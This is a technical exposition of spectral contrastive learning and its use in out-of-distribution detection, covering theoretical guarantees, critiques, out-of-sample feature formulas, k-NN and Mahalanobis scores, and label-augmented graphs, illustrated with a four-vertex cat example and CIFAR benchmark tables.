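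In the four-vertex example with two-dimensional features, the breed labels $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ are the sum of the first two eigenvectors, so the probe recovers them perfectly. The same features don't help separate sitting cats (vertices 1 and 3) from lying ones. A positive pair differs in posture with probability 0.35, so the bound on the mean squared error is $0.175/(1 - 0.3) = 0.25$. The best probe reaches exactly that value by outputting 0.5 for every cat, which is no better than guessing.

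### Earlier theories and independent views

Earlier guarantees assumed that the two copies in a positive pair are independent once the class is known. HaoChen and colleagues attribute this assumption to Arora and colleagues (2019), among others. It makes a proof much easier because a positive pair then behaves like two random images of one class, so pulling pairs together directly pulls the whole class together. For it to hold in the four-vertex example, a Ragdoll copy would have to be paired with itself and the other Ragdoll equally often, but the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3.

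Two crops of the same photograph are far from independent, even given its class. If one shows a black dog on snow, the other probably does too, and the label "dog" does not account for the color or the snow. Some theories condition on a hidden variable instead of the class, but the original photograph may be the only variable that makes the crops independent, and it is too complex for those theorems to give a useful bound.

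HaoChen and colleagues need only a weaker assumption, which concerns a random walk that repeatedly steps from a copy to one of its positive partners. Roughly, they assume that the walk's position within a class stops depending on where it started long before the walk reaches another class. In one of their examples, two points in the same cluster can lie further apart than the centres of different clusters. Grouping points by distance would fail there, but the theorem gives a small error even when the augmentation adds only a little noise.

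The guarantee applies to the spectral loss, while Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, derive bounds for InfoNCE, first assuming that augmented copies are independent and then that they overlap. They also construct features that classify no better than chance, even though they keep positive pairs together and spread evenly over the sphere, two properties often used to explain contrastive learning. Stronger augmentation helps by linking images of the same class, until it starts to link images of different classes.

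### With finite data

Theorem 4.3 covers features trained on $n_{\mathrm{pre}}$ unlabelled images and a probe trained on $n_{\mathrm{down}}$ labelled ones. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\alpha \log k}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^2} + \frac{ck}{\Delta_\gamma^2}\left(\hat{\mathcal{R}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n_{\mathrm{pre}}}} + \delta\right) + rC_k\sqrt{\frac{k}{n_{\mathrm{down}}}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\mathrm{down}}}}.$$

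The term with $\alpha$ remains even with unlimited data. $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network could fit random signs on a sample of $n_{\mathrm{pre}}/2$ inputs. $\Delta_\gamma$ is the gap between the $\lfloor 3k/4 \rfloor$-th and $k$-th eigenvalues, $C_k$ limits the size of the probe's weights, and $c$ grows with $k$ and the size of the features. The theorem requires $k \geq \max(4r + 2, 2m)$.

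HaoChen and colleagues estimate that keeping the error from limited pretraining data to $\epsilon$ requires a number of unlabelled images that grows like $m^6 R/(\epsilon^2\rho^4)$, where $R$ measures the complexity of the network. Doubling the number of clusters, $m$, multiplies this number by 64. Under the theorem, pretraining saves labels because the number of labelled images needed does not depend on $R$.

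### Accuracy on image benchmarks

HaoChen and colleagues compared the loss with SimCLR and SimSiam. SimSiam trains only on positive pairs and blocks the gradient through one of the two copies to keep the features from becoming identical. The researchers used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and the larger ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, with batches of 512, and ran both baselines themselves. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

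| Dataset | Epochs | SimCLR | SimSiam | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 83.73 | 87.54 | 88.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 87.72 | 90.31 | 90.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 90.60 | 91.40 | 92.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 54.74 | 61.56 | 62.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 61.05 | 64.96 | 65.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 63.88 | 65.87 | 66.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 43.30 | 34.82 | 41.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 46.46 | 39.46 | 45.36 |
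| Tiny ImageNet | 800 | 48.12 | 46.76 | 49.86 |

The spectral loss performs best on all three datasets after 800 epochs, but it beats SimSiam by less than one percentage point on CIFAR. Its lead over SimCLR on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 4.9 points at 200 epochs to 1.5 at 800, so part of its advantage is faster training. On Tiny ImageNet, SimCLR does better in all but the longest run.

Each figure for the spectral loss is the best result from three settings of the length cap $\mu$. The choice of $\mu$ matters most on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy after 800 epochs was 40.82% with $\mu = 1$, 49.86% with $\mu = 3$ and 47.84% with $\mu = 10$. With $\mu = 1$, the method would have scored below both baselines.

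On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the spectral loss for 100 epochs, in batches of 384, reached 66.97% accuracy. HaoChen and colleagues took the competing results from the SimSiam paper: 66.5% for SimCLR, 66.5% for BYOL, 67.4% for MoCo v2 and 68.1% for SimSiam. BYOL and MoCo v2 both rely on a slowly updated second copy of the network. The spectral loss was competitive without one, though not the best. These results show that the loss trains good features, but they do not test the theorem, since nobody measured $\alpha$ or $\rho$ for these datasets.

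### When altered images barely overlap

The theorem refers to the network only to assume that it can represent an ideal solution. Saunshi and colleagues argue that a guarantee of this kind can be empty. Suppose that no two images could ever yield the same altered copy. Every image is then a separate component of the graph, and exchanging the features of a Ragdoll and a Sphynx leaves the loss unchanged. Shuffling features among $N$ equally likely images in this way can turn any $k$-dimensional features into ones with an equal or lower loss and a classification error of at least

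$$\frac{1}{2} - O\left(\sqrt{\frac{k \log N}{N}}\right)$$

on a balanced two-class task. In the theorem, $1 - \gamma_{k+1}$ becomes zero, so the bound divides by zero.

A small overlap between augmented copies of different images does little to make the guarantee useful. If a classifier can identify the source image of a copy with error $\tau$, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when the training loss is within about $\tau^2$ of its minimum. In the CIFAR-10 test by Saunshi and colleagues, a classifier did this with accuracy above 99.5%, so $\tau$ is at most 0.005 and $\tau^2$ is at most 0.000025, ignoring constant factors.

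Their experiments with whole networks are harder to dismiss than that test. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that copies of different images could never be identical. Two architectures without built-in convolutions, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18, but classification from their features was almost at chance. The ResNet did not use the added pixels and still classified well. Even with SimCLR's usual augmentations, an adversarial training procedure produced features with a low loss and poor accuracy.

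This does not contradict the theorem, whose assumptions may not hold here, but it suggests that the theorem is not the main explanation for why contrastive learning works in practice.

### Clusters that a network can represent

HaoChen and Ma accepted much of this objection and revised the theory in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. In the revised theory, a cluster may contain many disconnected parts, as long as the network cannot tell them apart. The new assumption is that, for any function the network can implement, the average squared change across a positive pair inside a cluster is at least $\beta$ times the average squared change across two independent inputs from that cluster. The network must also be able to output a separate indicator for each cluster.

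Let $\alpha$ now be the probability that a positive pair crosses between clusters, and let $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ be the probabilities of the smallest and largest clusters. For a loss closely related to the spectral one, and with exactly as many dimensions as clusters, some linear probe has a squared error of at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \cdot \frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min} - \alpha}.$$

With ten equally likely clusters, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.022, and there are no hidden constants.

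The gain is largest on strings of +1s and −1s like those Saunshi and colleagues used. If augmentation leaves $s$ of the $d$ entries unchanged and one of those determines the label, a linear network needs only $s$ dimensions. An unrestricted function can minimize the loss with useless features in any dimension up to $2^{d-1}$, which is 524,288 for strings of length 20.

To see whether real networks are limited in this way, HaoChen and Ma trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 to produce $m$ uncorrelated outputs that change as little as possible between two copies of an image. Lower values mean that the network can divide the images more cleanly:

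| Outputs ($m$) | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.138 | 0.168 | 0.163 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.459 |

The jump at 300 fits the idea that these networks can represent only a limited number of clusters. This evidence is indirect because training may have missed a better division that the network could represent.

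The revised theory also leaves out the training algorithm. In the string experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the same small nonlinear network's accuracy from 74.1% to 89.5%, while the contrastive loss barely changed, from 5.039 to 5.040. And the new theorem no longer allows spare dimensions. When the network is limited, extra dimensions may capture the wrong functions and miss the useful ones, and HaoChen and Ma leave that case open.

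### Later work on the assumptions

Li and Neuman (2025), in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, address the assumption that the network can represent an ideal solution. For data on a smooth surface with Gaussian noise as the augmentation, they prove that a network of bounded size can approximate the eigenvectors. The required width depends mainly on the surface's dimension, not the number of pixels, but it is still large. For a 20-dimensional surface, it grows roughly as the number of data points to the power 0.83. The proof does not show that training finds such a network.

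Li and Neuman also object that similar classes, such as Huskies and Alaskan Malamutes, may lie on one continuous surface. The original theorem allows some edges between classes, but for breeds this close $\alpha$ may be too large relative to $\rho^2$ for the bound to be informative. This is a problem for near OOD detection, where OOD inputs closely resemble in-distribution ones.

Augmentation and architecture can partly compensate for each other. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) trained networks with InfoNCE on points from a sphere whose true coordinates they knew. When positive pairs varied in every coordinate, a linear map from the features recovered at least 99% of the variance in the true coordinates. When one coordinate stayed fixed within each pair, a generic network's features recovered only 5% to 25% in four of the five set-ups. Networks designed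 to invert the process that generated the data recovered at least 88% in the four set-ups where such a design existed. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's advantage over a plain fully connected network also grew when the augmentations left out cropping.

### Inputs outside the population

All of these guarantees concern inputs from the population the training data came from. In the four-vertex example, the ideal feature of every Ragdoll is (1, 0.894). If the trained network gave every Scottish Fold that feature too, the probe would still classify every Ragdoll and Sphynx correctly, and $\mathcal{E}(f)$ would still be zero. But no detector that uses only these features could tell a Scottish Fold from a Ragdoll.

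## Turning spectral features into a detection score

A detector needs a feature for every photograph it receives, including photographs that are not vertices of the ID graph, such as one of a Scottish Fold. Du and colleagues derive this feature from the photograph's similarities to ID inputs. A deployed system instead runs the photograph through the trained network and uses the output vector. The theory therefore describes a real detector only if both methods give similar features.

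### Placing an input by its connections

For $M$ OOD inputs and $N$ ID vertices, Du and colleagues put the normalised edge weights between the two groups into an $M \times N$ matrix, $\bar{A}_{\mathrm{OI}}$. Near OOD inputs have heavy edges to ID vertices, and far OOD inputs have few or weak ones. Adding the new inputs to the graph and recomputing its eigenvectors would amount to retraining, which a detector for an already trained network should avoid. Du and colleagues instead keep the ID matrix $F$ fixed and look for OOD rows whose dot products with the ID rows match the edge weights:

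$$\min_{F_{\mathrm{ood}}} \left\|\bar{A}_{\mathrm{OI}} - F_{\mathrm{ood}} F^\top\right\|_F^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

$$F_{\mathrm{ood}} = \bar{A}_{\mathrm{OI}} V_k \Gamma_k^{-1/2},$$

where the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors and $\Gamma_k$ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. Du and colleagues derive the formula by assuming a perfect fit, but least squares gives the same answer when the fit is imperfect. Dividing each row by the square root of the input's degree turns it into a feature.

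The result is simpler for a single input. Let $p_i$ be the share of the input's total edge weight that goes to ID vertex $i$. Before rotation, coordinate $j$ of its feature is

$$f_j(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma_j} \sum_i p_i\, f_j(i).$$

An input's feature vector is the average of the ID features, weighted by the input's connections to them, with each coordinate divided by its eigenvalue. The division undoes the shrinkage from averaging. In the four-vertex example, a Ragdoll has 90% of its connections to Ragdolls and 10% to Sphynxes, so the average of the second coordinate is 0.9 × 0.894 − 0.1 × 0.894 = 0.716. Dividing by the eigenvalue, 0.8, restores the Ragdoll's own value of 0.894.

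The same calculation places unfamiliar inputs. The shares in this table go to the two Ragdolls and then the two Sphynxes:

| Input | Shares | Feature | Distance to nearest ID feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Ragdoll | 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 | (1, 0.894) | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, tied equally to both breeds | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.894 |
| Unfamiliar, leaning towards Ragdolls | 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | (1, 0.447) | 0.447 |
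| Unfamiliar, tied to each breed as a Ragdoll is | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | (1, 0.894) | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, tied only to Ragdolls | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | (1, 1.118) | 0.224 |

The input with shares of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 has exactly the same features as the Ragdolls, so no score computed from these features can distinguish it from them. The last input looks slightly unfamiliar because it resembles Sphynxes less than real Ragdolls do.

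More dimensions can help. With $k = 4$, the features of the two Ragdolls are (1, 0.894, 0.775, 0) and (1, 0.894, −0.775, 0). The input that had the same features as them in two dimensions is now at (1, 0.894, 0, 0), a distance of 0.775 from each. The third coordinate shows that this input resembles both Ragdolls equally, which no real Ragdoll in this graph does. But adding dimensions also makes the features more sensitive to error, because dividing by an eigenvalue of 0.3 magnifies small mistakes in the shares much more than dividing by 0.8.

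The shares also leave out how strong the connections are. If all of an input's edge weights shrink by a factor of a million, its shares and feature stay the same. A far OOD input with weak, evenly spread connections therefore gets the same feature, (1, 0), as a near OOD input with strong ones. Strength would count if the degree were the sum of already normalised entries, which the wording of Du and colleagues allows. Dividing all those entries by four would then halve the feature. This reading fits their simulation better, because its near and far OOD inputs differ mainly in strength, with random similarities of up to 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

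If an input has no connections, its shares are zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no feature. Where the network places the input then depends on how it extrapolates. This may be the usual case for photographs, since the CIFAR-10 test by Saunshi and colleagues suggested that even copies of different ID images almost never coincide.

### Where the formula comes from

Spectral clustering assigns coordinates only to the points in its original matrix. Bengio, Paiement and colleagues (2003), in *Out-of-Sample Extensions for LLE, Isomap, MDS, Eigenmaps, and Spectral Clustering*, worked out how to add a point without recomputing the eigenvectors. They used the Nyström formula, an older tool for approximating solutions of integral equations. In the version scaled by square roots of eigenvalues, it gives the new point $x$ the coordinates

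$$e_j(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\gamma_j}} \sum_i v_j(i)\, \tilde{K}(x, x_i),$$

where $\tilde{K}$ is the normalised similarity. This is the matrix formula of Du and colleagues written out for one input. Bengio and colleagues also proved that the Nyström formula minimises the same kind of squared error. The error counts only the new point's similarities to the old points and ignores its similarity to itself.

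They tested several such extensions on 698 synthetic images of faces. They left one image out, predicted its position, and compared the prediction with the image's position when it was included. In most cases the error was no larger than the shift caused by replacing 1% to 4% of the training images. That is a good result for a new face from the same collection, but it is little evidence of how well the extensions would place a photograph of something else.

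The known error rates may not apply to OOD inputs either. *Out-of-sample extension of graph adjacency spectral embedding* (Levin, Roosta-Khorasani and colleagues, 2018) studies the least-squares approach that Du and colleagues cite as their model. It proves that the error for a new vertex shrinks at least as fast as $\log n / \sqrt{n}$, up to a constant, as the number of vertices $n$ grows. The proof assumes a random graph in which every vertex has a hidden position and the probability of an edge is the dot product of two positions. The new vertex must follow the same rule, which an OOD input may not do. With two dimensions in the cat example, an input tied to only one of the Ragdolls gets the same feature as one tied equally to both, because no two-dimensional position can represent the difference.

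Levin and colleagues' theorem also concerns a plain adjacency matrix of zeros and ones. *Limit theorems for out-of-sample extensions of the adjacency and Laplacian spectral embeddings* (2019) extends the analysis to embeddings from the normalised matrix, which is closer to what the spectral loss recovers.

*Scalable Out-of-Sample Extension of Graph Embeddings Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) replaced the formula with a neural network trained to model the embedding, because the formula needs more computation for each new point as the training set grows. In spectral contrastive learning, the network learns the ID features and a rule for all other inputs in one step rather than two. Du and colleagues treat their formula as the network's output for OOD inputs, but they do not prove that training on ID data alone produces that output.

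### Scoring by distance

A post-hoc score works on a trained network without changing it and needs only ID data. The k-NN score of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, is the distance from an input's feature to its $K$-th nearest ID training feature. The capital $K$ here avoids confusion with the number of dimensions, $k$. Sun and colleagues first scale every feature to length 1, so the score is

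$$S_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x) = \left\|z(x) - z_{(K)}\right\|, \qquad z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|},$$

where $z_{(K)}$ is the $K$-th nearest scaled training feature.

Suppose the cat detector has 100 training images at each vertex and uses two-dimensional features. Scaling moves the Ragdolls to (0.745, 0.667) and the Sphynxes to (0.745, −0.667). For any $K$ up to 200, known cats score 0, the input tied equally to both breeds scores 0.714, and the one tied more strongly to Ragdolls scores 0.308. The input tied only to Ragdolls scores 0.111, and the one whose features match the Ragdolls' still scores 0.

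The Mahalanobis score replaces the training features with a summary of each class. In the form given by *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), with the sign reversed so that a high value suggests OOD, it is

$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

$\mu_c$ is the mean feature of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training features around their class means, shared by all classes. The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID features vary little. If the features of cats of one breed have a variance of 0.01 in the first coordinate and 0.04 in the second, a deviation of 0.2 adds 4 to the score in the first coordinate but only 1 in the second. The input midway between the breeds scores 0.8/0.04 = 20. In the ideal two-dimensional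 example, cats of one breed have identical features, so the covariance is zero and the score is undefined.

The Mahalanobis score suits classes that form ellipsoids of the same shape, but it can fail when they do not, as with the four-dimensional features. The unfamiliar input has the same features as the average of the two Ragdolls, (1, 0.894, 0, 0), so the score rates it as more typical than any actual Ragdoll. The k-NN score with a small $K$ flags the input because no training cat has those features.

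Class means also require class labels, which may be unavailable if the network was trained without them. A single mean for all the ID data fails in the two-breed example. That mean is (1, 0), so the input tied equally to both breeds would get a score of 0, the lowest possible.

Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on real features, which rejected the hypothesis that each class follows a normal distribution. They then compared the k-NN and Mahalanobis scores on one CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy. Over five OOD datasets, k-NN had the better average FPR95, 29.15% against 37.94%, but the results varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis did much better on house numbers, with 9.24% against 27.97%, and much worse on photographs of places, with 83.50% against 47.84%. On a network trained with the supervised contrastive loss, k-NN again had the better average, 11.07% against 16.52%.

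The k-NN score requires keeping every training feature. For CIFAR-10, that means 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or 25.6 million numbers, while the Mahalanobis score uses ten class means and a covariance matrix, which take about 267,000. Sun and colleagues argue that keeping every feature is manageable, since approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. The Mahalanobis score can be numerically unstable because it requires inverting the covariance matrix.

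### A probe that has seen OOD examples

Unlike these scores, the linear probe in the theory of Du and colleagues needs OOD examples, which a deployed detector usually lacks. With enough of them, the probe can learn which direction matters and use a small but consistent difference along it. A distance score adds up deviations in all directions, so ordinary variation across 512 dimensions can hide a slight shift in one of them.

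However, examples of one kind of OOD input may not help detect another. In one test, Du and colleagues trained the probe on 75% of an OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. In a second, they trained it on 300,000 random images and tested it on different datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and no class labels, FPR95 on images of house numbers was 0.09% in the first test and 75.62% in the second.

But a k-NN score can also outperform a linear probe. In the two-dimensional example, the unfamiliar input tied equally to both breeds lies between them, so no straight line separates it from both. If the inputs are one-third Ragdolls, one-third Sphynxes and one-third unfamiliar inputs of this kind, every linear probe misclassifies at least a third of all inputs, while the k-NN score separates the unfamiliar ones perfectly.

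The same problem can arise for inputs other than cats. If all the retained eigenvalues were exactly 1, the formula would make every new feature a weighted average of ID features. A linear probe that classified all the ID features as ID would then classify every new feature as ID too. Dividing by smaller eigenvalues can move a new feature outside the set of such averages, but does not always do so. Probing error can therefore be high even when OOD inputs are not hidden among ID ones. A low error also does not prove that a detector built without OOD examples would find them.

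### Choosing the neighbour and the threshold

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $K$ from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues use 25 throughout. A small $K$ makes the score depend on a few training images, so one mislabelled or unusual photograph can make an OOD input look ID. A large $K$ reduces this effect, but an ID input's neighbours can then include images from outside its group.

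In the four-dimensional cat example, too large a $K$ can make the detector rank a Ragdoll as less familiar than an unfamiliar input. With 100 training images at each vertex and features left at their original length, a Ragdoll scores 0 for any $K$ up to 100, while the unfamiliar input between the two Ragdolls scores 0.775. For $K$ from 101 to 200, the Ragdoll's score rises to 1.549, the distance to the other Ragdoll, and the unfamiliar input still scores 0.775. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the largest values of $K$ that Sun and colleagues tried always reach into other classes.

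The threshold can be set without OOD data by choosing the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs, as FPR95 does. These inputs should not be the stored training images, because each of those is its own nearest neighbour, and the network may also place training images closer together than new ones. A threshold set on training images would be too strict and reject more than 5% of new ID inputs. A later change in image quality can also raise the rejection rate, for example if blurred photographs of known cats are further from the training features.

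Fixing the share of ID inputs that a detector accepts doesn't guarantee how many OOD inputs it catches or what share of its alarms are correct. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs are OOD and the detector catches all of them. If it accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID photographs, it flags the other 495, so 83% of its 595 alarms are false.

### Which layer to read

Like linear probes, detectors often use features from a layer before the projection network, where the eigenvector formula need not hold. Sun and colleagues, for example, search among the 512-dimensional features before the projection instead of its 128-dimensional output. An earlier layer may keep details that were not needed to minimize the loss, such as ear shape, but it may also keep irrelevant ones, such as the background.

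Du and colleagues took features from before the projection layer for CIFAR-10 and from the projection layer itself for CIFAR-100. Their CIFAR-100 results are therefore closer to what the theory describes, and any difference in results between the two datasets may be partly due to the choice of layer.

An invertible linear transformation of the features leaves a Mahalanobis score unchanged, because the covariance matrix changes to match, but it can change a k-NN score by changing the distances between features. A projection network with nonlinear steps, or with fewer outputs than inputs, can change both scores.

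### What the length of a feature reveals

Scaling features to length 1 makes a score depend only on their direction. Sun and colleagues consider this one of the keys to making k-NN work. It also improves the Mahalanobis score. On the image transformer SwinV2-B, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that shorter features got lower Mahalanobis scores whether the input was ID or not, so OOD inputs with short features were mistaken for ID. Scaling fixed this, and the scaled Mahalanobis score then outperformed k-NN in every case tested. The advantage that Sun and colleagues found for k-NN may therefore come from the scaling as well as the search for neighbours.

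Other evidence suggests that feature length is worth keeping. Le-Gia and Ahn (2023), in *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks only on ID data and tracked the length of their features. The features of both ID and OOD inputs lengthened rapidly in the first few epochs and then shrank, but those of the training inputs ended up longer than those of OOD inputs. CSI, an earlier detector based on SimCLR, used this difference by multiplying a feature's length by its cosine similarity to ID features.

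Le-Gia and Ahn explain the difference with a theorem. They model the features of two copies of one image as independent draws from the same normal distribution, with a mean of length $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ along the direction of the mean. The expected cosine between the copies rises with $\mu$ and is at most

$$\left(\Phi(\mu/\sigma) - \Phi(-\mu/\sigma)\right)^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The limit is 0.47 when $\mu/\sigma = 1$ and 0.91 when it is 2. Lengthening the features of training images is therefore an effective way to align their copies, and training applies no such pressure to OOD images.

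This evidence comes from a loss that compares features only by angle, so length can grow as a side effect. The spectral loss fits length directly. Its ideal features are longer for rare clusters, and the out-of-sample formula can make the features of unfamiliar inputs shorter or longer than ID features. In the two-dimensional example, known cats have length 1.34, the input tied equally to both breeds has length 1, and the one tied only to Ragdolls has length 1.5. If the length cap in HaoChen's released code is tight enough to shorten almost every feature, length no longer distinguishes inputs.

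Scaling can also hide an unfamiliar input that the original features would reveal. In the graph with two disconnected clusters that hold 90% and 10% of the probability, the ideal features can be (1.05, 0) and (0, 3.16). An input tied equally to both clusters is then at (0.53, 1.58), halfway between them. Scaling moves the clusters to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the input to (0.32, 0.95), which is 0.32 from the rare cluster and 1.17 from the common one. The rare cluster's longer feature contributes more to the average, so after scaling the input looks like a slightly unusual member of that cluster.

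## What class labels add: the graph and the bound

In the four-vertex cat example, two copies share an edge only if one photograph could produce both. The two-dimensional features give some unfamiliar cats the same position as a Ragdoll. Class labels give another reason to link two inputs. The added links can change the graph's eigenvectors and, through the out-of-sample formula, the features of unfamiliar inputs. This can help a detector by revealing a difference that the features had missed, but it can also hide one that they had recorded.

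### Edges between inputs of the same class

*When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds labels to the augmentation graph to study novel class discovery. In this task, a model receives labelled images of known classes and unlabelled images of new classes, and must group the unlabelled ones. Two copies of the same unlabelled image form a positive pair, as in the original graph. Copies of two labelled images drawn independently from the same class also form a positive pair.

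Du and colleagues adapt the graph to OOD detection, where every training image is ID. In the labelled version, each image gets both kinds of edge:

$$w^{(l)}_{xx'} = \phi_u\, w_{xx'} + \phi_l \sum_c q_c(x)\, q_c(x').$$

Here $w_{xx'}$ is the original edge weight, and $q_c(x)$ is the probability that altering a random photograph of class $c$ gives the copy $x$. The constants $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set the strength of the original edges and the label edges.

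Suppose altering a random Ragdoll photograph gives each of the two Ragdoll copies with probability 0.474 and each of the two Sphynx copies with probability 0.026, and the reverse holds for Sphynx photographs. With label edges alone, the positive partner of a Ragdoll copy would be each Ragdoll copy with probability 0.45 and each Sphynx copy with probability 0.05. Some edges between breeds remain because a heavily altered Ragdoll occasionally looks like a Sphynx. Setting $\phi_u = 0.5$ and $\phi_l = 0.25$ gives the label edges half the total weight, and the first row of the normalised adjacency matrix changes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.525, 0.375, 0.05, 0.05).

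Adding labels leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The eigenvalue for breed remains 0.8, while the eigenvalue for differences between cats of one breed falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Two-dimensional features use only the eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, so labels don't change them. In four dimensions, labels make one kind of unfamiliar input harder to detect. The distance between each Ragdoll and the input that resembles both equally falls from 0.775 to 0.548. With label edges alone, the distance would be zero, because all cats of one breed have the same label.

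The balance between the two kinds of edge also depends on the number of classes, because the formula adds one set of label edges per class. For CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues use $\phi_u = 0.5$ and $\phi_l = 0.25$, the same values as in the cat example. With ten classes, label edges make up 83% of the total weight. For CIFAR-100, they use $\phi_u = 3$ and $\phi_l = 0.0225$, so label edges make up 43%.

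### The five terms of the loss

The loss comes from expanding the squared error, as it did without labels. The edge weight is now a sum of two parts, so there are two terms that pull features together. The degree of each vertex also has two parts, and multiplying two degrees produces three terms that push features apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\phi_l \mathcal{L}_1 - 2\phi_u \mathcal{L}_2 + \phi_l^2 \mathcal{L}_3 + 2\phi_l\phi_u \mathcal{L}_4 + \phi_u^2 \mathcal{L}_5.$$

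$\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ use average dot products, and the other three use average squared dot products. The table gives their values for the cats, computed with the ideal two-dimensional features and the weights above.

| Term | Which copies it pairs | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_1$ | Copies of two images from the same class, summed over classes | 3.28 | −0.5 | −1.64 |
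| $\mathcal{L}_2$ | Two copies of one image | 1.64 | −1 | −1.64 |
| $\mathcal{L}_3$ | Copies of two labelled images, summed over all pairs of classes | 6.56 | 0.0625 | 0.41 |
| $\mathcal{L}_4$ | A copy from a given class and a copy of any image, summed over classes | 3.28 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| $\mathcal{L}_5$ | Copies of two independently drawn images | 1.64 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The contributions add up to −1.64, which again equals −(1² + 0.8²). Setting $\phi_l$ to zero leaves only $\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_5$, which together are the original spectral contrastive loss apart from a change in the length of the features.

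$\mathcal{L}_3$ includes pairs from the same class, so the loss both attracts and repels the features of two Ragdolls. As in the original loss, the repulsion limits the length of the features.

In novel class discovery, $\mathcal{L}_4$ pairs an image of a known class with an image of a new one, so it pushes known and new classes apart. In the version for OOD detection, both images are ID and may even show the same breed. No term in that version involves an OOD image, so any benefit for detection has to come indirectly, from how labels reshape the ID features.

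### When known classes help find new ones

Sun and colleagues show how labels can change which eigenvectors the features keep. In their example, the goal is to separate red from blue among four unlabelled objects, a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. Suppose augmentation links objects of the same shape with strength 0.5, objects of the same colour with strength 0.4, and each object to itself with strength 1. The leading eigenvector has the same value for all four objects, and its eigenvalue is 1.9. The eigenvector that separates cubes from spheres has eigenvalue 1.1, and the one that separates red from blue has 0.9. Two-dimensional features keep only the first two eigenvectors, so they record shape but not colour.

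If we add a labelled red cylinder and link it to both red objects with strength 0.4, the eigenvector that separates red from blue rises to an eigenvalue of 1.24 and displaces the one that separates the shapes. Any link stronger than about 0.16 would be enough, according to Sun and colleagues' formula. A grey cylinder wouldn't help, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the unlabelled objects. Labels can also do harm. If colour starts out slightly stronger than shape, the features already separate red from blue, but a labelled grey cube can strengthen shape enough to displace colour.

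Their general guarantee concerns the smallest squared error with which a linear function of the features can reproduce the labels $y$ of a new class, coded as 1 for members and 0 for other unlabelled inputs. Let $U_\flat$ contain the entries of the discarded eigenvectors for the unlabelled inputs, and $L_\flat$ their entries for the labelled inputs. The error is at most

$$\left\|(I - P)\, U_\flat^\top y\right\|^2,$$

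where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the rows of $L_\flat$. The vector $U_\flat^\top y$ describes the part of the new class that lies along the discarded eigenvectors. If it falls entirely within the space that the labelled data spans, the error is zero and a linear probe can identify the class perfectly. A second theorem expresses the same idea through the angle between the missing information and what the known classes supply, with an extra term for approximation error. Neither can predict in advance which known classes will help, because both require the true labels of the new ones.

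Tests on CIFAR images support the idea that the labels themselves help. Sun and colleagues grouped the images of the new classes by k-means clustering on the features and measured how well the groups matched the true classes:

| Known and new classes | New images only | All images, no labels | All images, known classes labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 5 and 5 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100: 50 and 50 | 51.8% | 53.3% | 64.0% |
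| CIFAR-100: 80 and 20 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 85.9% |

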